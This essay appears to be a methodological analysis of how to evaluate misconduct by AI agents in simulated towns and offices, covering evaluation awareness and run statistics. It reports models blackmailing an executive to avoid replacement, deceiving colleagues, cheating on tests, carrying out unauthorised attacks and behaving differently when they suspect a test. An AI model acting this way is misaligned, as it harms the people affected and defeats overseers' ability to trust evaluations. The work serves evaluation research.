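A model that recognises a simulation may lose a reason to avoid harm, since there are no real victims. If it recognises a test, it has a reason to do whatever it infers the researchers want. It will usually infer that they want good behaviour, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may also misbehave to please researchers.

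Emergence World's prompts contained plenty of clues that the world was simulated, such as numerical scores for the agents' needs. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe* reports that a group of agents apparently began to realise they might be in a simulation, but gives no count. None of the study's eleven indicators measures this suspicion, so readers can't tell whether the Claude agents suspected a simulation more often than the Gemini agents did.

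### How suspicion can distort a ranking

The best-known evidence that suspicion matters comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the cases where it said the situation was a test.

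Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *p* of its runs. Its measured rate of misconduct is then

measured rate = *p* × *r*(test) + (1 − *p*) × *r*(real)

where *r*(test) and *r*(real) are its rates with and without suspicion. Take two models that both have Claude's rates, 6.5% and 55.1%. If model A suspects a test in 10% of runs and model B in 70%, A's measured rate is about 50% and B's is 21%. B looks much safer, although the models behave identically whenever they judge the situation in the same way.

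The bias reverses if suspicion makes models behave worse. If the violation rate were 30% when models suspect a simulation and 5% when they don't, A would score 7.5% and B 22.5%.

The gap of almost 49 percentage points in Anthropic's comparison is too large to ignore, but it doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because Anthropic grouped the cases by Claude's own reasoning. Reading the emails more carefully might have made Claude both more suspicious and more cautious. Claude might also have called the situation a test to justify a decision it was already leaning towards.

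### How well can models detect tests?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92.

If a model can sort transcripts, that doesn't show it applies the distinction to its own situation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares drawing that conclusion to saying that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can recognise pictures of rooms.

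The same caution applies to evidence from inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of six open-weight models. The probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it might only be a difference in style.

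In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured both how often a model could recognise tests and how often it said it suspected one. When shown GPT-5.2's transcripts, a separate copy of the model classified at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Details of format, such as a request for a file called solution.py, often gave the tests away.

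GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test much less often, in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. A model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one.

A model can still suspect that it is in an evaluation after being told that it is in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* found that models whose system prompt described a deployment still gave a probability of between 15% and 55% that they were in an evaluation.

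Some suspicion may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Designers can fix an unrealistic computer system, but a model may reasonably doubt that anyone would give it a very high-stakes job. Similarly, better weather data in a simulated town won't make it normal for a language model to have an arson tool.

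### Suspicion in a world with several agents

Measurements from inside multi-agent worlds are rare. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides one from a simulated office where five agents on the same model assign staff to a project. Two of the agents act for Alice and Carol, who have each said in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because he harassed them. Either Alice or Carol has to work with him, and a fourth colleague's agent keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can't be honest, keep her secret and get her the task without Bob all at once.

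Taraz and colleagues ran the office ten times with each of seven open-weight models, giving 350 agents, and had an LLM judge search the agents' reasoning for signs of suspicion. The judge's first list contained 3,768 sentences, but 62% of them accurately described the agents' world, for example by saying that an agent's colleagues were AI assistants. After a second check removed these sentences, the models still differed greatly in how much suspicion their agents showed.

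| Model | Treated the situation, people or data as constructed | Noticed only how the simulation ran |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 6% |

Most agents in the last column noticed that a clock moved forward with every tool call. Of the 90 agents in the middle column, 73 reasoned about what the situation was for, 58 treated the people or the world as made up, and 34 explicitly called the situation a test. Many did more than one of these.

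Suspecting a simulation had no large effect on whether agents deceived. Among the agents acting for Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that treated the situation as constructed made false or misleading claims, compared with 66 of the 89 that voiced no such awareness. Most of this small gap arose because 31 of the 41 suspicious agents came from the two DeepSeek models, which deceived at a similar rate with or without suspicion. DeepSeek V4 Pro's agents, for example, deceived in 11 of 15 cases when suspicious and 4 of 5 when not. Taraz and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

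This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because blackmail is a far more obvious thing to test for than a polite excuse at work. A model that suspects it is being tested can only behave well for the test if it correctly guesses what the test rewards. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that the test probably required it to keep the reason about Bob secret, an interpretation that makes a misleading excuse more tempting.

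In a mixed world, agents could also pass their suspicions on. If one agent posts on the town's billboard that nothing is real, its neighbours may become suspicious too. A count of suspicious agents would then no longer show which models became suspicious on their own.

### The ape-language critique

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute make a broader criticism of research into whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their makers don't want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took it as a sign of linguistic creativity. The excitement faded after Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

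Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a famous case, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Reports rarely mentioned that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.

They also object to missing controls. A model that handles two conflicting instructions badly looks sinister if one of them is to shut down, but nobody would be alarmed if it did equally badly when told to recommend two different desserts. The designers of a simulated town could add a similar control by banning a harmless act, such as painting a bench, and rewarding it as much as theft. If agents broke both bans equally often, the theft count would be better evidence of how the model handles conflicting instructions than of its readiness to harm others.

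Their third complaint is that studies lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The fourth is that studies use mentalistic language, which attributes beliefs and desires to models. Antena 3 reports that Mira and Flora, two agents on Gemini, fell in love, and that Mira ended its own life "overwhelmed by guilt" after they had set fires. The log can record affectionate messages and calls to the arson tool, but not love or guilt. Summerfield and colleagues suggest thinking of a model as an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves offstage.

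They anticipate the objection that a single case is enough to reveal a worst-case risk. They accept that anecdotes can raise an alarm, but want to know whether the behaviour recurs. Another objection is that models' written reasoning openly shows scheming. They find this suggestive, but note that the text may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer. They also concede that AI develops so fast that a study with every possible control might appear too late.

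They give a weaker answer to another objection, that a model able to scheme is dangerous whatever its tendencies. They reply that people can simply tell a compliant model what to do, but this would also let a criminal direct it.

The office experiment shows that researchers can meet much of this criticism. Taraz and colleagues never told the agents to deceive, defined deception by behaviour instead of intent, and reported how often it happened. In one version, Alice's agent could accept a colleague's request for a 4 pm task and then claim that it couldn't make Bob's meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight of ten runs. In the control, where Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent usually asked to move the 4 pm task, so the clash was an excuse and not a real obstacle.

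### From simulated crime to deployment

Emergence AI argues that its town is closer to real use than ordinary tests are. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the company compares those tests to exams. It can point to its long runs and to agents that do what many deployed agents will do: keep their memories, search the real internet and deal with neighbours whose behaviour nobody scripted.

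On the other hand, stealing a credit in the simulation harms no real person. Few companies would give an agent a tool for burning down buildings, or let it die for lack of energy. A deployed agent is more likely to cause harm with ordinary tools, such as email or payments. The town may therefore be more useful for finding out how trouble starts than for estimating how often it will happen. Taraz and colleagues likewise don't claim that their deception rates apply outside their one scenario.

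Williams and colleagues tested whether a simulation can predict real behaviour. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misconduct in those replies with its rate after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misconduct, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming its rates would match the previous model's.

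The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Emergence World is much further from any real deployment than a replayed ChatGPT conversation, so its crime rates need at least as much checking.

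In 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, including cancelling a stranger's gym booking and incidents during cyber security tests. These cases confirm that misconduct also happens outside simulations, but they don't validate any simulated town's crime rate or its ranking of models.

The actor analogy has a problem, because an actor normally knows when the play is over and a model may not. Taraz and colleagues cite an AI Security Institute report on agents that were acting on the real internet but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and explained away evidence that the people were real. If a model can mistake a real company for a simulated one, how it behaves when it thinks nothing is real matters to operators too.

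### Checking for suspicion

Designers can start by removing accidental clues. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that operated a simulated space habitat. One noticed that the equipment readings were all zero and reported that the simulation "has not ticked". The researchers then ran the simulation for 24 simulated hours before the agents arrived, and replaced placeholder names with the names of living astronauts. After these changes, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, but this doesn't prove that they believed the habitat was real.

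Asking a model directly whether it suspected a simulation can reveal suspicions it never mentioned. Researchers should ask after the run, since the question itself may plant the idea. They should also include transcripts from real deployments, because a model that calls everything a test has not shown that it can tell the difference. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one such measure, the realism win rate, which tests whether the model can tell audits from real transcripts.

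Written reasoning is useful where vendors make it available, but Taraz and colleagues' first list shows how easily a judge can mistake an accurate remark for suspicion. Comparing models this way also requires similar access to each one's reasoning. If one vendor publishes only summaries, its model may seem to suspect a simulation less often because readers see less of its reasoning.

Varying the realism gives stronger evidence, because the researchers control which agents see which clues. They could run every model in a town with obvious signs of a simulation and in one without them, then ask the models afterwards whether the signs changed what they believed. If the models' ranking stays the same even though suspicion differed between the towns, evaluation awareness becomes a less likely explanation for the ranking.

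Researchers should also break down each model's results by what its agents said about the world, with separate rows for agents that called it real, agents that called it a simulation or a test, and agents that said nothing about it. Counting the silent agents as believing the world was real would hide any suspicion they didn't voice. An agent may change its mind during a 15-day run, so researchers should record when it first mentions a simulation and report its violation rates before and after that point.

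## How many runs does a comparison need?

Splitting one run's agents by what they believed about their world leaves only a few in each group. Adding more agents or days helps less than one might expect, because they all share the same town's history. Researchers have to restart the town from the beginning several times to find out how much of a result is luck.

### Why the world is the unit

Emergence World logged 70,489 actions, but they come from only five towns. They provide a lot of evidence about what happened in those towns, but very little about how the choice of model affects towns in general.

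The agents in a town provoke and copy one another, so their violations tend to rise and fall together. Chance differences early in a run also grow over time. Akkil and colleagues observed that small first-day differences in the tools agents chose and how they talked grew into quite different behaviour by the second week.

A thought experiment by George Pólya shows why a longer run doesn't solve this. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending mostly on the first few draws. A town could develop a steady crime rate in much the same way if each fight made another fight more likely and each friendly conversation made another friendly conversation more likely. A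 longer run would measure that rate more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal that a second run might have settled at a very different rate.

The standard formula for the effective sample size shows how much information is lost when agents share a world:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of agents in each world and *r* is the correlation between agents in the same world. Suppose a world has ten agents. If *r* is 0, they are independent and count as ten. If *r* is 1, they all behave alike and count as one. At *r* = 0.5, they provide as much information about their model as 1.8 independent agents would. At the same correlation, a world of a thousand agents is equivalent to about two independent agents, while three separate worlds of ten are equivalent to 5.5.

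Estimating *r* requires comparing the differences between agents with the differences between runs, so it can't be done with a single run. The value of *r* could even be slightly negative, for example if the town has few credits and each theft leaves less for other thieves. Without repeated runs, it is safest to treat each world as one observation.

The same problem affects ordinary tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in the average score) of 0.44 points. Allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34, about three times as large. Measurements from one simulated town are related in the same way as questions about one passage.

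Miller advised researchers to publish standard errors, adjust them for related questions, and compare two models question by question where possible. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for such calculations on test results. It notes that every method in the library is decades old, and that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

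### What a few runs can show

Suppose three runs with model A produce 2, 5 and 9 crimes, and three with model B produce 40, 75 and 300. Every B run has more crimes than every A run, but this could still be luck. An exact permutation test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. In that case, every way of dividing the six totals between the models would be equally likely. There are 20 ways to choose which three totals belong to A, and only two of them separate the models completely, one with A lower and one with B lower. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

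With *n* runs for each model, the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided test is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* runs from 2*n*. For three runs each, that is 2/20, or 0.1, even if B's runs had thousands of crimes.

Runs without any violations need a different calculation. If a share *q* of all possible runs would contain a violation, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper bound:

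upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs per model | Smallest possible p-value | Upper bound on the share of runs with a violation, if none had one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 20 | Far below 0.001 | 14% |

The first row describes the published Emergence World results. The Claude world had no crimes in one run, which is compatible with a model whose agents commit at least one crime in most runs. Researchers would need 59 runs with no crimes to bring the upper bound down to 5%.

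With one run per model, a permutation test gives no evidence of a difference between the models, even if one town has 683 crimes and the other has none, because the test makes no assumption about how much runs of the same model vary. If earlier runs had shown that totals for the same model rarely differ by more than a factor of two, a gap of several hundred would be convincing even with one run each. Only repeated runs can show this, so it matters whether a company publishes them.

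### Why crime counts vary so much

The simplest statistical model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which suits events that occur independently at a constant rate, such as typing errors. Its variance equals its mean. If a town's crimes followed this distribution and averaged 200 per run, about 95% of runs would have between 172 and 228.

Crimes in a simulated town are not independent, because a punch can start a feud. Runs can also settle at different underlying rates, as the urns do. The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation:

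variance = μ + μ² / *k*

Here μ is the mean, and a small *k* means that runs differ a lot. With a mean of 200 and *k* = 2, about one run in seven would have more than 350 crimes. Under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, such a run would be practically impossible. A researcher who wrongly assumed a Poisson distribution would therefore mistake ordinary variation between runs for a difference between models.

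Emergence World, which reports two crime totals for its mixed world, 237 and 352, may be an example. If the totals came from different runs, the models and setup would have been the same, yet the Poisson model would put the chance of so large a gap at about two in a million. The two totals might instead reflect different definitions of crime.

The security test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet gives firmer evidence of clustering. If the 19 actions had been scattered at random over the 122 runs, they would have fallen in about 18 different runs, but they fell in only 10. Some of this clustering reflects differences between models, since AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. But those 17 must also have been clustered, because they fell in at most nine runs.

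A negative binomial model can also adjust for how long each town lasted, but three or four runs are too few to estimate *k* well. Researchers with so little data should rely on a permutation test and report every run's total. With more runs, they can use a hierarchical model, which estimates variation within and between runs separately. AISI designed its HiBayES framework for such layered data.

### What "several times" supports

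According to Akkil and colleagues, each world kept its general character over several runs. This is stronger evidence than the single published runs alone. Suppose "several" means three, and someone who didn't know which model was used in each run sorted the 12 single-model runs into four groups of three by outcome. There are 369,600 ways to assign four model names to 12 runs, three each, and only 24 of them match the groups perfectly. If each group turned out to contain the three runs of a single model, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the choice of model would almost certainly have affected the outcome in this setup.

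But the people who judged the outcomes consistent knew which model was which and used loose labels for the outcomes. They also don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. The statement gives reasonable support to broad contrasts, such as that Grok's town dies out and Claude's doesn't, but not to any particular number.

A Claude town with five thefts could still have counted as stable, so readers don't know whether the other Claude runs were also free of crime. The claim that Claude's agents behaved worse among other models has even weaker support, because it rests on three acts by one agent on one day. Every run of the mixed world could have had the same general character even if Kade threatened and robbed people in only one of them.

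Publishing a table of every run, with its crimes, deaths and number of days, would show whether Claude's zero and the fall in Grok's violations recur. Publishing the full logs would also let outsiders estimate *r* and test whether the first week of one run predicts the second week of another.

### Choosing a run to show

A published example can show readers how a feud develops, which a table of totals can't, but choosing the example is difficult. Suppose five runs have 40, 60, 90, 150 and 683 crimes. The median is 90 and the average is about 205, which is not close to any of the five counts. The most eventful run makes the best story but is the least typical.

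With eleven indicators, there may be no run that is typical on all of them. Suppose a run counts as typical on an indicator when it falls in the middle half of the runs. If the indicators were independent, only one run in 2,048 would be typical on all eleven. Real indicators are correlated, so the true share is higher, but a run with an average number of crimes may still have an unusual number of deaths.

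Choosing which runs to publish after seeing the results can also make models that behave identically look different. If both models' crime totals follow the same bell curve, and a researcher shows the worst of five runs for one and the best of five for the other, the two runs will differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average. Nothing suggests that Emergence AI did this, but it doesn't explain in its account of the experiment how it chose the published runs. A fair method would be to pick a run at random before looking at any results, or to publish the run with the median number of crimes.

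### Eleven indicators and a moving finish line

Testing many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. If two models behave identically and a researcher tests them on eleven independent indicators at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Akkil and colleagues ran no significance tests, but a reader who scans eleven indicators for the largest gap also risks mistaking chance for a real difference.

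The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For eleven tests, this gives 0.0045, and a p-value that low requires at least six runs per model. Comparing all four models in pairs raises the number of tests to 66 and the minimum to seven runs per model. Choosing one main outcome beforehand, such as successful thefts per agent-day, and treating results on the others as suggestions for later experiments requires fewer runs.

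Researchers also need to decide in advance when to stop adding runs. Someone who tests the results after each batch and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 will too often find a difference that isn't there. With five equally spaced checks, a standard test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Stopping once an estimate is precise enough is much safer, because it doesn't favour results that show a difference. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable.

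Preregistration means publishing these decisions before the first run. For a simulated town, the plan would include the number and length of the runs, the main outcome, the codebook and the statistical test. It should also state when researchers may discard a run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in an AISI test on a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Leaving out the twelfth hardly matters, because counting it as a failure would still give 11 out of 12. But in a town where agents die when requests fail, an outage could decide the result of a run, so researchers shouldn't choose whether to count that run after seeing its result.

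### Comparisons with hundreds of runs

AISI has also published comparisons based on far more runs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed an unauthorised attack on outside software during simulated security tests, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

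Souly and colleagues don't state the total number of runs behind these percentages, but they ran each of the 90 scenarios in the main comparison five times, which makes about 450 runs per model. Each run was a separate simulation, so no agent could influence another run, but five runs of the same scenario are still likely to resemble one another. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the two extreme assumptions.

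| Assumption | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All 450 runs are independent | 25% to 34% | 4% to 9% |
| The five runs of each scenario count as one | 21% to 39% | 3% to 13% |

The intervals stay well apart even under the harsher assumption, so the difference between these two models is very unlikely to be due to chance. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from a smaller set of scenarios. If that set had produced 50 independent runs, for example, the upper bound would be 5.8%, just below Sol's measured rate.

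Souly and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra in ten scenarios that had drawn the most violations from it in early testing, and it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. That 52% would greatly exaggerate the model's usual rate if quoted without their explanation of how they picked the scenarios. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed was off limits, the count fell to 4 of 49. Hundreds of runs can therefore give a precise rate for one set of instructions, but the rate may still be quite different under another.

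Even hundreds of runs may not be enough to rank models that behave similarly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models cheated in AISI's security tests. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 17%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) are within that interval. Two models with true rates of 14.1% and 12.6% would need about 8,000 runs each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

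### Long runs or many runs

Nobody is likely to run a 15-day town simulation 8,000 times, so these comparisons can establish only large differences. With five runs per model, a permutation test will give a p-value below 0.05 only if nearly every run of one model is worse than nearly every run of the other.

However, a handful of runs need not be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's company-network test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve runs at those prices would cost about $2,000 and $5,000 respectively. For Emergence World, 20,000 requests of 10,000 tokens each would cost roughly $660 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the four models. The real prompts may have been several times longer, but most companies could still afford five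 runs, which could all happen at once.

Researchers with a fixed budget still have to choose between long runs and many runs. Suppose the budget covers 30 simulated days per model. Two 15-day runs per model can't produce a p-value below 0.33, while six five-day runs per model can reach 0.002. But in Emergence World, five-day runs would have missed Kade's retaliation and every lie the judge flagged in the Claude world, since these began on the tenth day. Some of AISI's attack runs also reached their budget limit while the model was still stuck at an early stage, so Souly and colleagues regard the published attack rates as minimums.

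Setting the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for repeated runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions. In a town with live news and weather, runs would still differ at a temperature of zero.

Saving the town on the tenth day and running ten continuations from there is more useful. It can show whether Kade would usually retaliate after two fires at its home. But the continuations all share their first ten days, so they can't show how often a town reaches that point.

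If the budget allows, researchers can start ten five-day runs of each model and let three of them, chosen at random beforehand, continue to the fifteenth day. The short runs would provide the main comparison between models, and the long ones would show what a five-day test misses. If they instead continued the towns that looked most interesting on the fifth day, the long runs would exaggerate how much usually goes wrong later.

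## Which experiments separate the model from the setup?

Researchers who rerun the same simulated town learn only how the models behave in that setup, no matter how many times they run it. To separate the model's effect from the setup's, they have to vary both and decide beforehand which difference they want to estimate.

### Naming the difference

Let *y*(*m*, *s*) be the violation rate we expect from model *m* in setup *s*. A comparison of models A and B can aim at either of these quantities:

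difference in one setup = *y*(A, *s*) − *y*(B, *s*)

average difference = the mean of *y*(A, *s*) − *y*(B, *s*) over a stated range of setups

An operator needs to know how the models differ in its own system. Researchers who make a general claim need the average difference across setups, and have to state the range of setups it covers, such as all English prompts that ban theft and give each agent a job.

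Measuring a difference between models in one setup does not establish a general difference between them. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) describes groups of agents on different models that held the same discussions with the same personas. It concludes that the uniform design allows "a clear attribution of observed behavioral differences to model-specific factors". This attribution holds for those discussions and personas, but other personas might have produced other differences.

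*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) handles the problem better, although it studies social rules rather than models. It words each rule in many ways, tests the wordings on several models, and compares each run with a baseline on the same model without the rule. The average then applies to a stated pool of wordings rather than one sentence. Researchers comparing models could give every model the same pool.

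### Crossing models with setups

A factorial design runs every model in every setup. The invented example below has two models and two prompts, the original and a neutral version without the invitations to violence. Each figure is the share of actions that are violations.

| | Original prompt | Neutral prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Model B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
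| Gap | 4.8 points | 0.3 points | 2.55 points |

A researcher who used only the original prompt would report a gap of 4.8 percentage points between A and B. Under the neutral prompt, the gap is only 0.3 points. Most of the original gap is therefore an interaction, because the original prompt affects A far more than B. A violates more often than B under both prompts, so the ranking stays the same.

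The average gap depends on how much weight each prompt gets. It is 2.55 points if both count equally, but would be 0.75 if nine in ten deployments used something like the neutral prompt.

Splitting up the variance starts from the overall average of 1.425%. Model A's average is 1.275 points higher, and the original prompt's average is 1.175 points higher. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts 3.875% for A under the original prompt. The actual rate is 5.0%, and the remaining 1.125 points are the interaction. With two models and two prompts, squaring 1.275, 1.175 and 1.125 gives the variance due to the model, the prompt and their interaction. If repeated runs of the same model and prompt also vary, with a variance of 1.0, the total variance is about 5.3.

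| Source | Variance | Share | What a large share allows researchers to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.63 | 31% | The models differ on average across these setups |
| Setup | 1.38 | 26% | The prompt changes the violation rate, averaged over these models |
| Interaction | 1.27 | 24% | The gap between the models depends on the prompt, so a claim about it must name the prompt |
| Run | 1.00 | 19% | A single run is a poor guide to what a model usually does in that setup |

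A share doesn't measure how serious a difference is, because a model can account for most of a very small variation. Shares also depend on the scale. A logarithmic scale treats a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% the same as one from 2% to 4%. If the researcher ignores run variance and compares the logarithms of the four rates, the model's share rises from 38% to 61% and the interaction's falls from 30% to 10%. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty by comparing eight statistical models before dividing agents' success between the language model and the software around it.

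The result also depends on which models are compared. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reports that, for five models on medical tasks, the model accounted for 57.5% of the variance on average, and changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness in all four environments. When only the three main models were compared, the harness mattered more in one of the four environments. Saying that "the model explains 58% of performance" without listing the models would therefore be misleading.

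The variances also show how to spend a fixed number of runs. If researchers sample *p* setups from the stated range and do *r* runs in each, the standard error of the average difference is

√(2 × (*I* / *p* + *R* / (*p* × *r*)))

where *I* is the interaction variance and *R* the run variance. Suppose *I* is 1.2, *R* is 1.0 and the budget covers ten runs per model. Ten runs in one setup give a standard error of 1.6 points, while one run in each of ten setups gives 0.7. Extra runs in the same setup can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having tested only that setup. If the target is the difference in one named setup, however, the interaction is part of the answer, and ten runs there give a standard error of 0.4.

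A design with only one run per setup can't separate the interaction from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by a language model, and uses three repeats for that reason. For a simulated town, two or three runs in each of several setups would be a sensible compromise.

Testing every combination of model and setup is practical for short games. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models, telling each whether a rival was ahead or behind and by how much, then revealing one of four moves by the rival. Covering every pairing and case took 896 conversations for each table of payoffs. Full coverage is harder in longer simulations, such as a town. Four models, two prompts, two sets of rules and two sets of roles make 32 combinations, or 96 runs with three repeats. Researchers can run half the combinations, chosen so that every model gets each prompt, rule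 set and role set equally often, but they then cannot tell some combined effects apart.

### Swapping the model at one moment

Models that start in identical towns soon face different situations, because their agents make different choices. Researchers can avoid this by saving a town's state, restoring it and changing the model for a single decision.

Kade, an agent running on Claude, threatened Flora over the fires at its home. The researchers would restore the town to the moment before the threat, send Kade's prompt to each of the four models 100 times and record the first action in each reply. If Claude threatened or robbed Flora in 55 replies and Grok in 60, the situation would explain most of Kade's behaviour. If Claude did so in 55 and GPT-5-mini in none, the model would matter a great deal in that situation.

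This supports a claim about how models respond to the same history, but that history came from one model. Kade's memories are in Claude's words, and another model might continue in the same style or find them confusing. An agent running on Grok might have fought Flora on the second day or died on the fourth, and so never reached that moment. Researchers should therefore save moments from every model's town and test every model on all of them.

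Experimenters should also choose the moments for swapping models by a rule, such as every fiftieth turn, and include quiet moments. Choosing only moments when Claude's agents went on to break a rule would select the situations that provoke Claude and miss those that provoke other models. Some swaps should also continue for several days to capture feuds.

### Scripts in place of neighbours

A scripted agent follows a fixed rule, so researchers know exactly what the model under test is responding to. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had four models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model played against a copy of itself and against four scripts. One script always cooperated, one always defected (betrayed the other player), one copied the model's last move and one chose at random.

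Ye and colleagues gave the model a persona with instructions to maximise its payoff and look for patterns to exploit. They wrote the persona as plain sentences, a bullet list or a table. The figures below show the absolute change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, when they replaced the plain sentences with a list or table. The figures for scripts are averages over all four scripts.

| Model | Bullets, against scripts | Bullets, against a copy | Table, against scripts | Table, against a copy |
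|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

The bullet list had a much larger effect on GPT-5.2 when it played a copy of itself than when it played other opponents, perhaps because each defection provoked another. The table appeared to make no difference when copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, but it changed the model's behaviour towards other opponents by an average of 59 points. Tests in a single-model world could likewise miss a problem that appears only when its agents meet different agents.

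Scripted neighbours let researchers test how a model treats a known kind of neighbour. The result may not apply to neighbours that negotiate or hold grudges, and the harness can still distort it. In Ye and colleagues' game, for example, the software counted a reply as a defection if it couldn't read it after one retry, so a model that often got the format wrong would have looked less cooperative.

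An agent that picks its actions at random also shows how easily violations happen in a given setup. If it commits 30 thefts a day and a model's agents commit two, the model is avoiding theft, or at least choosing other things to do. A low count is little evidence that the model avoids theft if the random agent rarely manages to steal either.

Researchers can also remove the neighbours' influence altogether. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) recommends pairing simulations with controls in which the agents don't interact. The comparison would show how much of a change in an agent's answers or plans comes from contact with others. However, the control can't directly measure most violations, such as robbery, because they require another agent.

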